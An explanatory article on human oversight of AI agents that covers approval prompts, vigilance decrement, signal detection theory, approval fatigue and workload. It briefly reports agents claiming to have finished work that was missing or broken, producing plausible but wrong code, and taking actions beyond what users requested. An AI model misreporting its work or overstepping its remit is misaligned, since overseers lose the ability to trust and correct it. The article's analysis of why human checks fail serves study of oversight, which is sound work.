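# The human overseer of an AI system: vigilance, workload, trust and responsibility

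## The job of overseeing an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system means that at least one person supervises the system and can influence what it does or undo its effects. Organisations in healthcare, finance and public administration rely on it to catch AI mistakes, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk uses. The overseer is the person formally responsible for watching the system and stepping in when it goes wrong. This may be a radiologist who checks a program's reading of a head scan or, increasingly, a software developer who has given a task to an AI agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages.

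A developer starts a session by describing the goal, the limits and what would count as success. The agent then reads files, edits them and runs commands while a log scrolls past. Partway through, it stops until the developer approves or refuses a shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system) or a change to the code. The developer then waits while the agent works. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) draws on interviews with 12 people at a large technology company whose agents kept them waiting for 15 seconds to several minutes at a time. Some developers read the log while they wait, and others start a second agent on another task. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues observed 19 experienced developers working on their own projects. One mentioned watching YouTube. Another described reading for a bit, doing something else, and stopping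 the agent if a later look showed something badly wrong.

When the agent finishes, the developer reads the changed lines, runs tests and tries the feature by hand. They then accept the work, fix it themselves or send the agent a correction and check again. Developers also step in while the agent is working. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), 65% said they had stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

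Screen recordings give a rough idea of how overseers spend their time. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) recorded ten experienced developers using an agent to add features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines. The four who passed most of the tests and could explain their work spent about a quarter of the session watching the agent and 1.5% looking at source code. Another developer passed 112 of the 136 tests but scored zero on the questions about how the work had gone and how the solution worked. The sample was only ten people on one codebase, and recordings show which window was open, not necessarily what the person was paying attention to.

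### Three ways to oversee

Definitions of oversight tend to agree that the overseer watches the system and can intervene. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operation or effects. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that oversight is a deliberate activity that aims to reduce risk, and that it works to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, a user who happens to notice a mistake is not an overseer, and somebody has to assign the role and train a person for it.

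An overseer can do the job at three points. In action approval, they must agree to each step before the system takes it. In live monitoring, they watch the system work and can interrupt it. In after-the-fact review, they check the finished product.

What an overseer can see and still prevent depends on when they check the work. A reviewer of the finished code will miss a command that deleted data, or a file read that exposed a password, if it left no trace in the code. Someone who approves actions can stop them, but has to judge each step more or less in isolation, before there is a product to look at. Someone monitoring live can see the work as it unfolds, but has to keep watching.

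Few people seem to monitor agents continuously. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 and found that they rarely monitored agents live. When the developers talked about oversight, they mostly talked about review. The interviewers suspect that the developers rarely watched because they delegated work in small pieces, which the agent finished quickly, so there was little to watch. A year later, 57% of the respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey said that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The two findings may conflict less than they appear to, since "watching" could easily describe the on-and-off reading that Park and colleagues saw.

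Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not reliably take the same care when approving its actions. Of the 105 developers in the survey who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other respondents was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. The answers are self-reported, so the exact shares deserve limited weight, but they suggest that an organisation cannot assume that careful code reviewers also approve actions carefully.

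Overseers can do some of the work in advance. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study set limits on the agent, for instance by listing things it must never delete, and drafted plans with it. This preparation leaves less to oversee. Organisations can also add layers of oversight above the person who checks single outputs. Gaube and colleagues describe system designers who look for a decline in performance over many cases, and compliance officers who can order a model to be retrained.

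### Why a person does it

One reason to have a person oversee an AI system is to catch errors that technical safeguards miss. People may also judge unusual cases better than a system built on typical ones. A second reason is to protect people's rights. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that an overseer can stop a wrong decision before it takes effect while a system is running, for example when a welfare claimant's income records contradict one another. A third reason is to have someone answerable. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues read and approved every line of agent-written code, because colleagues make decisions in meetings that depend on the developer knowing exactly how the code works.

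Oversight can serve one of these reasons without serving the others. A person who signs off on everything can be held responsible but catches no errors and protects nobody. The EDPS warns against using human involvement in this way, to deflect accountability for what the system decides.

Overseers may struggle to catch an AI system's errors, because organisations often install the system expecting it to decide better than the people who must check it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, made the same point about computers that follow fixed rules. If the computer decides faster than the operator and takes more into account, the operator cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. This objection is strongest where human judgement is worse than the system's in every respect. It is weaker where people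 and systems make different mistakes, or where the overseer has information that the system lacks.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues argue that if the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Their examples come from several settings, but one case can illustrate all four conditions. Suppose a university uses an AI tool to rank applicants and asks a member of staff to oversee the ranking.

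Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. The staff member has it if the admissions committee acts on their corrections, but not if they submit corrections with a button and nobody looks at them. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option and compare it to a broken stop button. Something similar happened in Britain in 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and, according to the EDPS, the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

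Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. A staff member who sees only the ranked list, without the applications behind it, cannot tell a sound rejection from an unfair one. An overseer can meet this standard without knowing many other things, such as how the tool works internally.

Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Lack of sleep weakens it, and tedium can too. If the system's rankings have been fine for weeks and the work is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, the fault is in how the work is arranged, and telling the staff member to concentrate will not help much.

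An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk. A racist overseer could use their position to push down applicants of colour whom the tool had ranked highly, and would need causal power, epistemic access and self-control to do it well. Less extreme cases are probably more common, such as an overseer whose duty to reduce the risk conflicts with having to fill the year's places by Friday.

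On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for the outcome, which is why intentions are a separate condition. The framework rests on argument rather than experiment, and words like "sufficient" and "fitting" leave a lot open. Sterz and colleagues argue that this vagueness is justified because settings differ. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas for the admissions tool it may be enough that the overseer can disregard its output. That seems right, but an organisation still needs a measurement to tell whether its overseer is good enough.

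### Hits, false alarms and rare errors

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose applying signal detection theory to the search for inaccurate and unfair outputs. Psychologists have long used this theory to describe how people pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is an error, so flagging a wrong output is a hit, letting it through is a miss, and flagging a correct output is a false alarm. The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of correct outputs flagged.

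The theory supposes that each output leaves the overseer with some degree of suspicion. Correct outputs produce a range of suspicion around a low average, wrong ones a range around a higher average, and the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the level of suspicion at which the overseer decides to flag. In the simplest version, where both ranges are bell curves of equal width, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the two quantities as

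d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

where z converts a proportion into its position on a standard bell curve. A higher c means that the overseer wants more evidence before flagging.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. An overseer with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% catches 8 of the errors and also flags about 50 of the 990 correct outputs. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64, their sensitivity (d′) is about 2.5, which is good. Yet only 8 of their roughly 58 flags, or 14%, are real errors.

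Now let the same overseer become more reluctant to flag, or less, with d′ unchanged:

| Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (c = −0.4) | 95% | 20% | 9.5 | 198 | 5% |
| Middle (c = 0.4) | 80% | 5% | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| Strict (c = 1.1) | 56% | 1% | 5.6 | 10 | 36% |

Even the strict overseer, who raises fewer false alarms but misses more than four errors in ten, is wrong about most flags. This is because errors are rare. There are 99 correct outputs for every wrong one, so a small share of the correct outputs outnumbers a large share of the wrong ones. If 100 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the middle overseer would catch 80 and raise 45 false alarms, so most of their flags would be right. With only 10 errors, an overseer would need a d′ of about 3.2 to catch 80% of them and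 be right about half the flags.

The flags are still useful, because the middle overseer has narrowed 1,000 outputs to 58 that contain 8 of the 10 errors. But someone has to check those 58, and most of the checks will find no error.

Which criterion is best depends on what the mistakes cost. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) works with the criterion that maximises the expected payoff, given a value for each of the four outcomes. The standard result is that the overseer should flag an output when their suspicion is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one, where

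β = (number of correct outputs ÷ number of wrong outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

if one counts hits and correct passes as costing nothing. Here the first factor is 99. The middle overseer's cut-off corresponds to a β of about 2.7, which is the best choice if a miss costs about 36 times as much as a false alarm. The strict overseer's β is about 15, which is best if a miss costs about 7 times as much. So the strict overseer is no worse at telling errors apart. They are behaving as someone would who thought misses fairly cheap, and whether that is a mistake depends on what the outputs are for.

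Separating d′ from c also helps with diagnosis. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which concerns language models as overseers, sets out two rival predictions about what happens when a recommendation comes with a long, rigorous-looking account of how the system reached it. The account might lull the overseer, making errors harder to tell from sound work and lowering d′. Or it might give the overseer more to doubt, so that they reject more of everything and only c changes. Accuracy could drop in either case, but the remedies would be quite different.

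The model simplifies by using a single d′ for each overseer. Some errors are much easier to see than others, so in practice d′ is an average over the mix of errors the system makes.

### From control rooms to fluent errors

Research on this kind of job began with machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, modelled "supervisory control", in which people supervise partly automated underwater vehicles from a distance. *Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983) listed similar jobs in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft and ships. Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves the operator with two tasks, monitoring the system and taking over when it fails, and makes both harder by removing the everyday practice that had prepared people for them.

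Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Park and colleagues mapped the work of the developers they studied onto these stages, with some changes. The first round of teaching became part of planning, because a plan in ordinary language already serves as the agent's instructions. Review became a separate stage. A plan never captures everything the developer wants, and the agent guesses the rest, so someone has to check the result against what the developer intended.

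The larger difference is in how the systems fail. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously", and warned that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. Silent failure is therefore older than AI, but a language model's wrong answer usually looks as finished as a right one, with no sign of the error. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 39% of developers said they often met output that was plausible but incorrect, and 41% said agents often claimed to have completed work that had missing or broken parts.

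*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how people handle such errors. In the study, 36 participants each used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct on two of the tasks. On two others it failed the supplied checks, with a comment that pointed to the fault. On the remaining two it contained a silent defect, which passed the checks and which participants could find only by reading the code closely, thinking through the requirements or writing their own tests. The instructions had said that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants readily identified the faults that the checks exposed, but they fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

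A hit rate of 39% is low, particularly as a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, compared with 1 in 100 in the worked example. We cannot tell from the hit rate alone whether participants were unable to see the defects or were too ready to accept code that had passed its checks, but there is some evidence for each. Those who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, against 5.8 for those who missed it. Those who missed it may have stopped too early, although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair itself. Skill also mattered: beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the groups at either end were small, with six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

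## Vigilance: watching for rare failures

The programmers who overlooked most of the silent defects encountered them often. Many overseers instead spend hours checking output that is nearly all sound, and they must not miss the rare failure. This takes vigilance, which *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines as the ability to monitor one's surroundings and detect rare but critical events.

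In everyday speech, people don't clearly distinguish vigilance from arousal, alertness and sustained attention. Arousal is how activated the body is, from drowsy to overexcited. Alertness is its mental counterpart, a readiness to respond to whatever turns up. Neither has a target, so an overseer can be wide awake and ready to act while looking at the wrong screen. Vigilance and sustained attention both have a target, and Hemmerich and colleagues separate them by intensity. Driving through a city at rush hour takes sustained attention because there is always something to process, while driving down a long, empty motorway takes vigilance because almost nothing happens and the driver still has to notice when something does. On this definition, a developer who reads two hundred changed lines closely is sustaining attention, and one who waits for something odd to appear in a log is being vigilant.

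These distinctions matter when choosing a remedy. In work that Hemmerich and colleagues review, caffeine helped people stop a countdown more quickly, a task that always calls for the same response. An overseer also has to decide each time whether they are looking at a failure, and faster reactions are not enough for that. Some researchers see no need for the distinctions. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of experiments, uses the dictionary definition of vigilance, "alertly watchful".

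### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of their job. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface one step every second and skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes. Participants had to report each skip. About one movement in every hundred was a skip, the same rate as the 10 wrong outputs in 1,000 in the earlier example.

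Some participants watched for two hours without a break. Their detection fell steeply over roughly the first half hour and stayed low afterwards, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Participants who had a half-hour break after their first 30 minutes recovered fully. In another version, people watched the clock while waiting for a telephone call. Waiting made their detection worse overall, but it rose sharply when the call came after an hour with a message urging them to try harder. Mackworth also warned people that a particular period would be dangerous and that they should expect more signals in it, but this had no effect. Feedback on their performance did help, according to Klein and Feltmate.

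Later experiments used more realistic displays. In 1978 the American aviation regulator, the FAA, published a test of 52 people who each watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. The screen always showed 16 targets, and ten times in each half hour the characters beside one of them changed. People took longer to notice the changes as the session went on.

The half hour does not hold for every task, though. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe a task in which people watch a series of images, most shown for 800 milliseconds, and must spot the few shown for 1,120. Detection drops within three minutes. Hemmerich and colleagues add that the familiar curve, steep and then flat, describes a group's average and rarely fits any one person in it. An organisation therefore cannot work out a safe shift length from Mackworth's results.

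### Why detection falls

One explanation is that monotonous tasks lower arousal, which in turn impairs detection. If so, detection should follow the bodily signs of arousal, and anything that raises the watcher's arousal should help. The telephone call fits this explanation, but other evidence fits less well. Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026), in *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, measured 38 air traffic controllers before and after their shifts. Physiological signs of arousal declined, but the controllers as a group did not get correspondingly worse on a standard reaction test. The sample was small, and the decline in the researchers' combined index was not statistically significant. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants' arousal fell gradually over the session while their detection improved. They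 fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Seeing their first-round results in between may have had the same effect as Mackworth's feedback.

On a second account, watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than the watcher can restore it. Performance should then decline faster when signals are harder to tell apart, and rest should help. Both happen, and lack of sleep makes the decline worse. This account also helps explain why an afternoon of watching a quiet log is tiring, which surprises people who have never done the job. Aich and colleagues trace the point to Warm, whose research group found that people experience a vigil as stressful and effortful even though they are hardly doing anything.

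The effect of the telephone call is hard to explain by depletion, because a message to try harder does not replenish anything. Defenders of the depletion account can reply that people hold a reserve and draw on it only when the task seems worth the effort. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one version of this idea, in which the reserve is glycogen stored in the brain, but regard it as largely untested.

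A third family of explanations holds that attention drifts because a vigil is dull and almost never rewards the person keeping it. Easy, monotonous tasks should then produce the worst lapses, and variety or reward should reduce them, which is nearly the reverse of what the depletion account predicts. There is evidence for this too. People have done worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, they report more stray thoughts as a session goes on, and they perform better on more engaging versions of a task. Rewards also help, though only briefly. In the opportunity-cost version, people weigh the value of continuing against the value of whatever else they could be doing, usually without being aware of it. A developer who can start a second agent while the first one works always has a more valuable alternative to watching.

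If people miss failures because they have disengaged, a visible failure should make them attentive again, though perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found weak evidence of this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The evidence is weak because only six people contributed to the second figure and the order of tasks differed between the groups.

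Depletion and disengagement may both be real, with depletion occurring under high workload and disengagement under low workload. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one experiment in which performance declined under both low and high mental load but held steady under moderate load, and another that failed to reproduce this pattern. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026), a review of 34 studies, concludes that controllers do worse when they have either too little or too much to do, and that current monitoring equipment cannot reliably distinguish the two conditions. This makes it hard to choose a remedy, because a second task may help a bored watcher re-engage but will make an exhausted one perform worse. Breaks are safer because they should help under any of the three explanations.

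### Worse at seeing, or slower to speak up

When a watcher reports fewer signals over time, either their sensitivity has fallen or their criterion for reporting one has become stricter. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent suspected in 1961 that a stricter criterion was the usual cause, and researchers have argued about it ever since.

The first two experiments to address the question, both published in 1963, had opposite results. Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, whose participants watched a clock hand for brief pauses, found that sensitivity fell. Klein and Feltmate point out that Broadbent and Gregory's participants did not detect fewer signals as time went on, so there was no decrement to explain. When the psychologist John Swets reviewed the field in the 1970s, he found more than ten studies with no fall in d′.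 He also found a cluster with a clear fall, all by Mackworth and Taylor and all using the same continuous clock. Some researchers proposed that sensitivity falls when events come quickly and the criterion shifts when they come slowly.

Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. People raise very few false alarms in a vigil, and Skinner and Giesbrecht explain why this makes a stricter criterion look like lost sensitivity. Suppose a watcher starts with a hit rate of 80% and one false alarm in 200 ordinary events, which gives a d′ of 3.4. The watcher then becomes stricter, and the hit rate drops to 60%. If d′ has not changed, the false-alarm rate should now be about 0.08%, so the researcher will probably count no false alarms in 200 events. Because d′ cannot be calculated from a rate of zero, the researcher will put in a small number instead, commonly half a false alarm. This gives a d′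 of 3.1, and the watcher appears to have become worse at seeing.

Lapses of attention cause a similar confusion. Suppose the overseer who caught 80% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate is now distracted for a quarter of the watch and flags nothing during that time. Their hit rate falls to 60% and their false-alarm rate to 3.75%. The calculated d′ falls from 2.5 to 2.0 and c rises from 0.4 to 0.8, even though, while paying attention, the overseer detected errors just as well as before and was just as strict about what to flag.

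The evidence now leans towards stricter criteria and lapses of attention as explanations, and loss of sensitivity is the most doubtful of the three. Hemmerich and colleagues report that the first study to estimate all three separately found signs of each, but later studies using the same method found only the stricter criterion and the lapses to be reliable. If that holds for people who oversee AI systems, a tired overseer could have caught most of the errors they miss by looking properly or being readier to object. Clearer displays would then help less than getting overseers to look and making it easy for them to raise a doubt.

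Observers can't easily tell whether someone is paying attention. Aich and colleagues note that air traffic control logs record events but not the controller's attention, so lapses don't show up in them. Measuring activity can also mislead. In the programming experiment, participants spent 62% of their time not typing on tasks where they fixed the silent defect, presumably because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing were not reliable indicators either.

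### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a watch, which is called the prevalence effect. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which a row of six disks appeared every two seconds and participants looked for rows where one disk was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. When targets were more common, people caught a larger share of them and raised more false alarms. Sensitivity did not change over the session.

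Some of this is what a sensible person would do. The best cut-off, β, rises as errors get rarer, and in the simple equal-width model c = ln(β) ÷ d′. Suppose that the overseer's sensitivity stays at about 2.5 and that a miss always costs 36 times as much as a false alarm. If they choose the best criterion each time, they end up here:

| Wrong outputs in 1,000 | Best criterion (c) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
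|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.6 | 96% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 80% | 5% |
| 1 | 1.3 | 46% | 0.5% |

So a careful overseer whose eyesight and values haven't changed goes from catching nearly every error to missing more than half, only because the system has improved. Their total losses need not rise, since they miss about four errors per 1,000 outputs when 100 are wrong, and about half an error per 1,000 on average when one is wrong. But an organisation that tested its overseers on a batch full of errors would badly overestimate what share they would catch in ordinary work. Planting known errors among the outputs (seeded errors) shifts the criterion back towards flagging, because overseers then expect errors more often.

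People do not calculate β, and they rarely know how common errors are. They have to estimate the error rate from the outputs they see, and after a few hundred sound ones the natural guess is that there are no errors. Time on watch and the rarity of errors can then reinforce each other. In the 1969 data, the criterion became stricter as the session went on, and more so when targets were rare.

### Is it only a laboratory effect?

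Human factors researcher Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. On this view, experimenters create the decline by forcing people to keep watch when they did not choose to, on a task where a miss has no consequences. People left to themselves would look when it seemed useful.

Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study that supports Hancock's view, in which people inspecting mammograms for signs of cancer did not lose sensitivity over time. They suggest that the stakes explain this. The stakes may not be the whole reason, since people also sustain their performance better when they control the pace of the work, as someone going through a set of images often can.

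Hemmerich and colleagues point to studies showing that vigilance also declines outside the laboratory. Drivers in partly automated cars become worse at detecting critical events as a journey goes on, including on real roads, and researchers have found similar declines in surveillance and military monitoring. These people had a good deal to lose, so the decline is not just a product of boring experiments with nothing at stake.

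The driving studies do not refute Hancock's claim about the cause, however, because someone whose car steers itself is also keeping a vigil that a machine requires. Most overseers of AI systems are in a similar position. They watch because a law, an employer or the product's design requires it, and the system sets the pace. They are therefore exposed to the problem even if imposed vigils are its only cause.

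### Approval prompts

Action approval ought to prevent the simplest kind of lapse, where nobody is looking at all, because the agent waits for an answer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a study that gives an idea of how often people still let a dangerous action through. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

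The drop from 17% to 5% looks like Mackworth's curve, and most discussion of the study has concerned fatigue. Simon Willison, an independent developer, wanted outside confirmation of the company's security claims but did not doubt the effect on people. "Confirmation fatigue is real", he wrote in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). But fatigue during the session explains few of the misses. If all 1,053 testers had refused at the early rate of 17%, about 179 of them would have caught the command instead of 143. The other 874 or so would still have approved it, so most of the failure was there from the beginning and needs another explanation.

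Rarity could be one reason the testers in Anthropic's study missed 86% of the dangerous commands. Each tester met only one among dozens of ordinary commands, and nobody had told them to expect any. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands against the clock. Players knew that some commands were threats, and about 34% were. The average player missed about a third of them. The prevalence effect would produce a difference in this direction, but the commands, players and instructions also differed between the two studies. The hit rate also doesn't measure how many safe commands a player blocked. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

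Targets were also common in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excess actions and allowed 94.1% of the requested ones. Counting refusals of requested actions as false alarms gives a d′ of about 1.8, which is respectable. The misses are also more excusable than approving a dangerous command. For example, 30 of the 34 let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm a flight, a call many users might have welcomed.

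Yan's participants spent a total of about 142 seconds on their 18 decisions, which is too short for a vigilance decrement to develop. Another group set standing rules in advance and saw fewer prompts, about 11 on average. They approved 67% of the excess actions put to them, against 40% in the group that decided everything. The comparison is loose, because people in the rules group saw only the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about. Still, it suggests that cutting the number of prompts does not by itself make people examine the rest.

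### A tired watch or a habit

Approval fatigue is the habit of agreeing to repeated requests without examining them. Anthropic's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Approval fatigue resembles a vigilance decrement but may be a different thing.

In Mackworth's task, the watcher normally does nothing and fails by missing a signal, whereas an overseer answering approval prompts normally presses "yes" and fails by approving something they should have refused. The overseer's task resembles the Sustained Attention to Response Task, a laboratory test in which people press a key for every digit except, say, three. Skinner and Giesbrecht note that many researchers think this test measures something besides vigilance, namely the ability to hold back a response that has become automatic. An overseer can be attentive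 and looking at a dangerous command, yet approve it before they finish reading.

If the trouble is a vigilance decrement, it should depend on time on watch and clear up after a break. If it is habit, it should depend on how many similar prompts the person has answered, carry over to the next day, and weaken when the request looks different. Anthropic's figures cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because testers who had answered 50 prompts had also been working longer.

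Developers' own accounts sound more like habit than tiredness. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, participants described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts, and skipping review when they were in a hurry. Hurry is a third explanation, separate from tiredness and habit. The distinction also matters for tools that learn from past approvals, because a tool that treats hurried approvals as considered ones will learn the wrong preferences.

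In Anthropic's data on real use, users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they evidently do push back on some things. The same users approve 97% of permission prompts, or 93% in the earlier post, which on its own would seem to point to habit as well.

By itself, though, a 97% approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully users review requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the rest are fine, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Users who approve 97% refuse 30 requests in 1,000, so at least 29 of those refusals are of requests that aren't dangerous. These users may be refusing too often, or they may have other reasons to refuse, such as an agent that has misunderstood the task. An overseer who refused 3% of requests at random would have the same approval rate as one who examined every request and refused 3%, but would catch only 3% of the dangerous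 ones on average.

The comparison with plans has the same weakness. A plan is a proposal about how to do the work, and a developer may well want to change two plans in five but object to almost none of the commands that follow. A plan is also written in ordinary language, arrives once, and concerns something the developer has an opinion on. The gap between 3% and 39% shows that people will engage with a request for approval when there is something in it to discuss. To show that they neglect requests to approve commands, we would need to know how many of the approved commands they should have refused.

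Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused ordinary prompts (their false-alarm rate) or how that rate changed as they refused the dangerous prompt less often. If they refused about 3% of ordinary prompts, as users do, their hit rate of 13.6% gives a d′ of only 0.8, which means they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused 0.1%, d′ would be 2.0, which means they could tell the difference fairly well but were extremely reluctant to act on it. If the decline came only from a stricter criterion, refusals of ordinary prompts should have fallen too. If the testers were becoming worse at seeing the difference, those refusals should have held steady or risen.

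### What the testers had at stake

The test environment could have biased the 13.6% in either direction. The testers were not working on their own code, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about, and some may have approved it because they correctly judged that nothing would happen. This would make the 13.6% too low as an estimate for working developers. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful and could make the figure too high. Random error is a minor concern with a sample of this size, since the margin is about two percentage points either way.

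Anthropic also had an interest in the result, though that is no reason to think the counts are wrong. The company published it to justify a new default, in which an automated check replaces most approvals by the user, and it compared the testers with that product. It is therefore worth examining choices that could have biased the comparison, such as which command the vendor used and how the testers were paid, since people paid by the session have a reason to hurry.

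The decline from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall rate, because Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Each tester met only one such prompt, so the figures compare different people at different points. Someone who clicks quickly gets through more prompts in a session than someone who reads them. If the dangerous prompt appeared at a fixed time, or if only some sessions reached 50 prompts, the late group would contain more quick clickers, who would have done badly at any point. That would explain part of the drop. This objection fails if the vendor assigned positions at random and all sessions were long enough.

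Some misses have nothing to do with the state of the overseer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them the user had switched off the prompts or otherwise allowed everything, which many people do as they gain experience. In 31 the user did see a prompt, but it showed only the command and not its effect on their files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Even a fully vigilant person would approve it, because concentrating does not reveal what the script will do. Anthropic's testers presumably had less of this problem, as the company calls the swapped command clearly dangerous.

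More prompts can therefore leave people worse protected. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the busier guard can be less safe. The argument rests on a model of a tiring reviewer, not an experiment with people, but Anthropic's rates allow a rough check. If a reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous commands among the first 50 prompts of the day and 5% among the other 450, the reviewer would stop about 6% of all dangerous commands, even if the long list contained every one. If a list of five contained only half of the dangerous commands, the same reviewer would stop 8.5%. On these numbers, the short list does better as long as it includes more than about 37% of the dangerous commands. Both results are poor, and the calculation assumes that the reviewer never recovers during the day.

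Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions when they make high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice is compatible with its study if such reviews are few and the reviewer knows the consequences of a mistake, as the readers of mammograms did. The study cannot show whether people do better under those conditions, because its testers had no live systems at risk.

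## Workload: too much to check and too little to do

A reviewer who receives 500 requests a day has too much to check, and one who receives five may have too little to do. Psychologists describe both problems in terms of mental workload, the mental effort a task takes relative to what the person can give.

Workload depends on how difficult the tasks are and who is doing them, as well as how many there are. Approving ten commands that list the files in a folder takes less effort than working out whether one change to a payment system is safe. A newcomer would also find that change harder to check than the engineer who built the system would.

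Workload also differs from fatigue, which builds up over time and persists after the work stops. Tired people have less capacity, so the same review is a heavier workload late in the day than in the morning. But people can also tire when their workload is low, such as when they watch a log with little activity.

### Measuring workload

The most widely used measure is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how much effort and frustration it involved, and how well they think they did. In the full version, they also compare these six items in pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. An item's weight is the number of times they chose it in the 15 comparisons. Many researchers skip this step and take a plain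 average, which can give a very different score. Suppose an overseer's ratings out of 100 are 80 for mental demand, 70 for time pressure, 60 for effort, 40 for frustration, 30 for performance and 5 for physical demand, and their weights run from 5 down to 0 in the same order. The weighted score is 65 and the plain average is 48.

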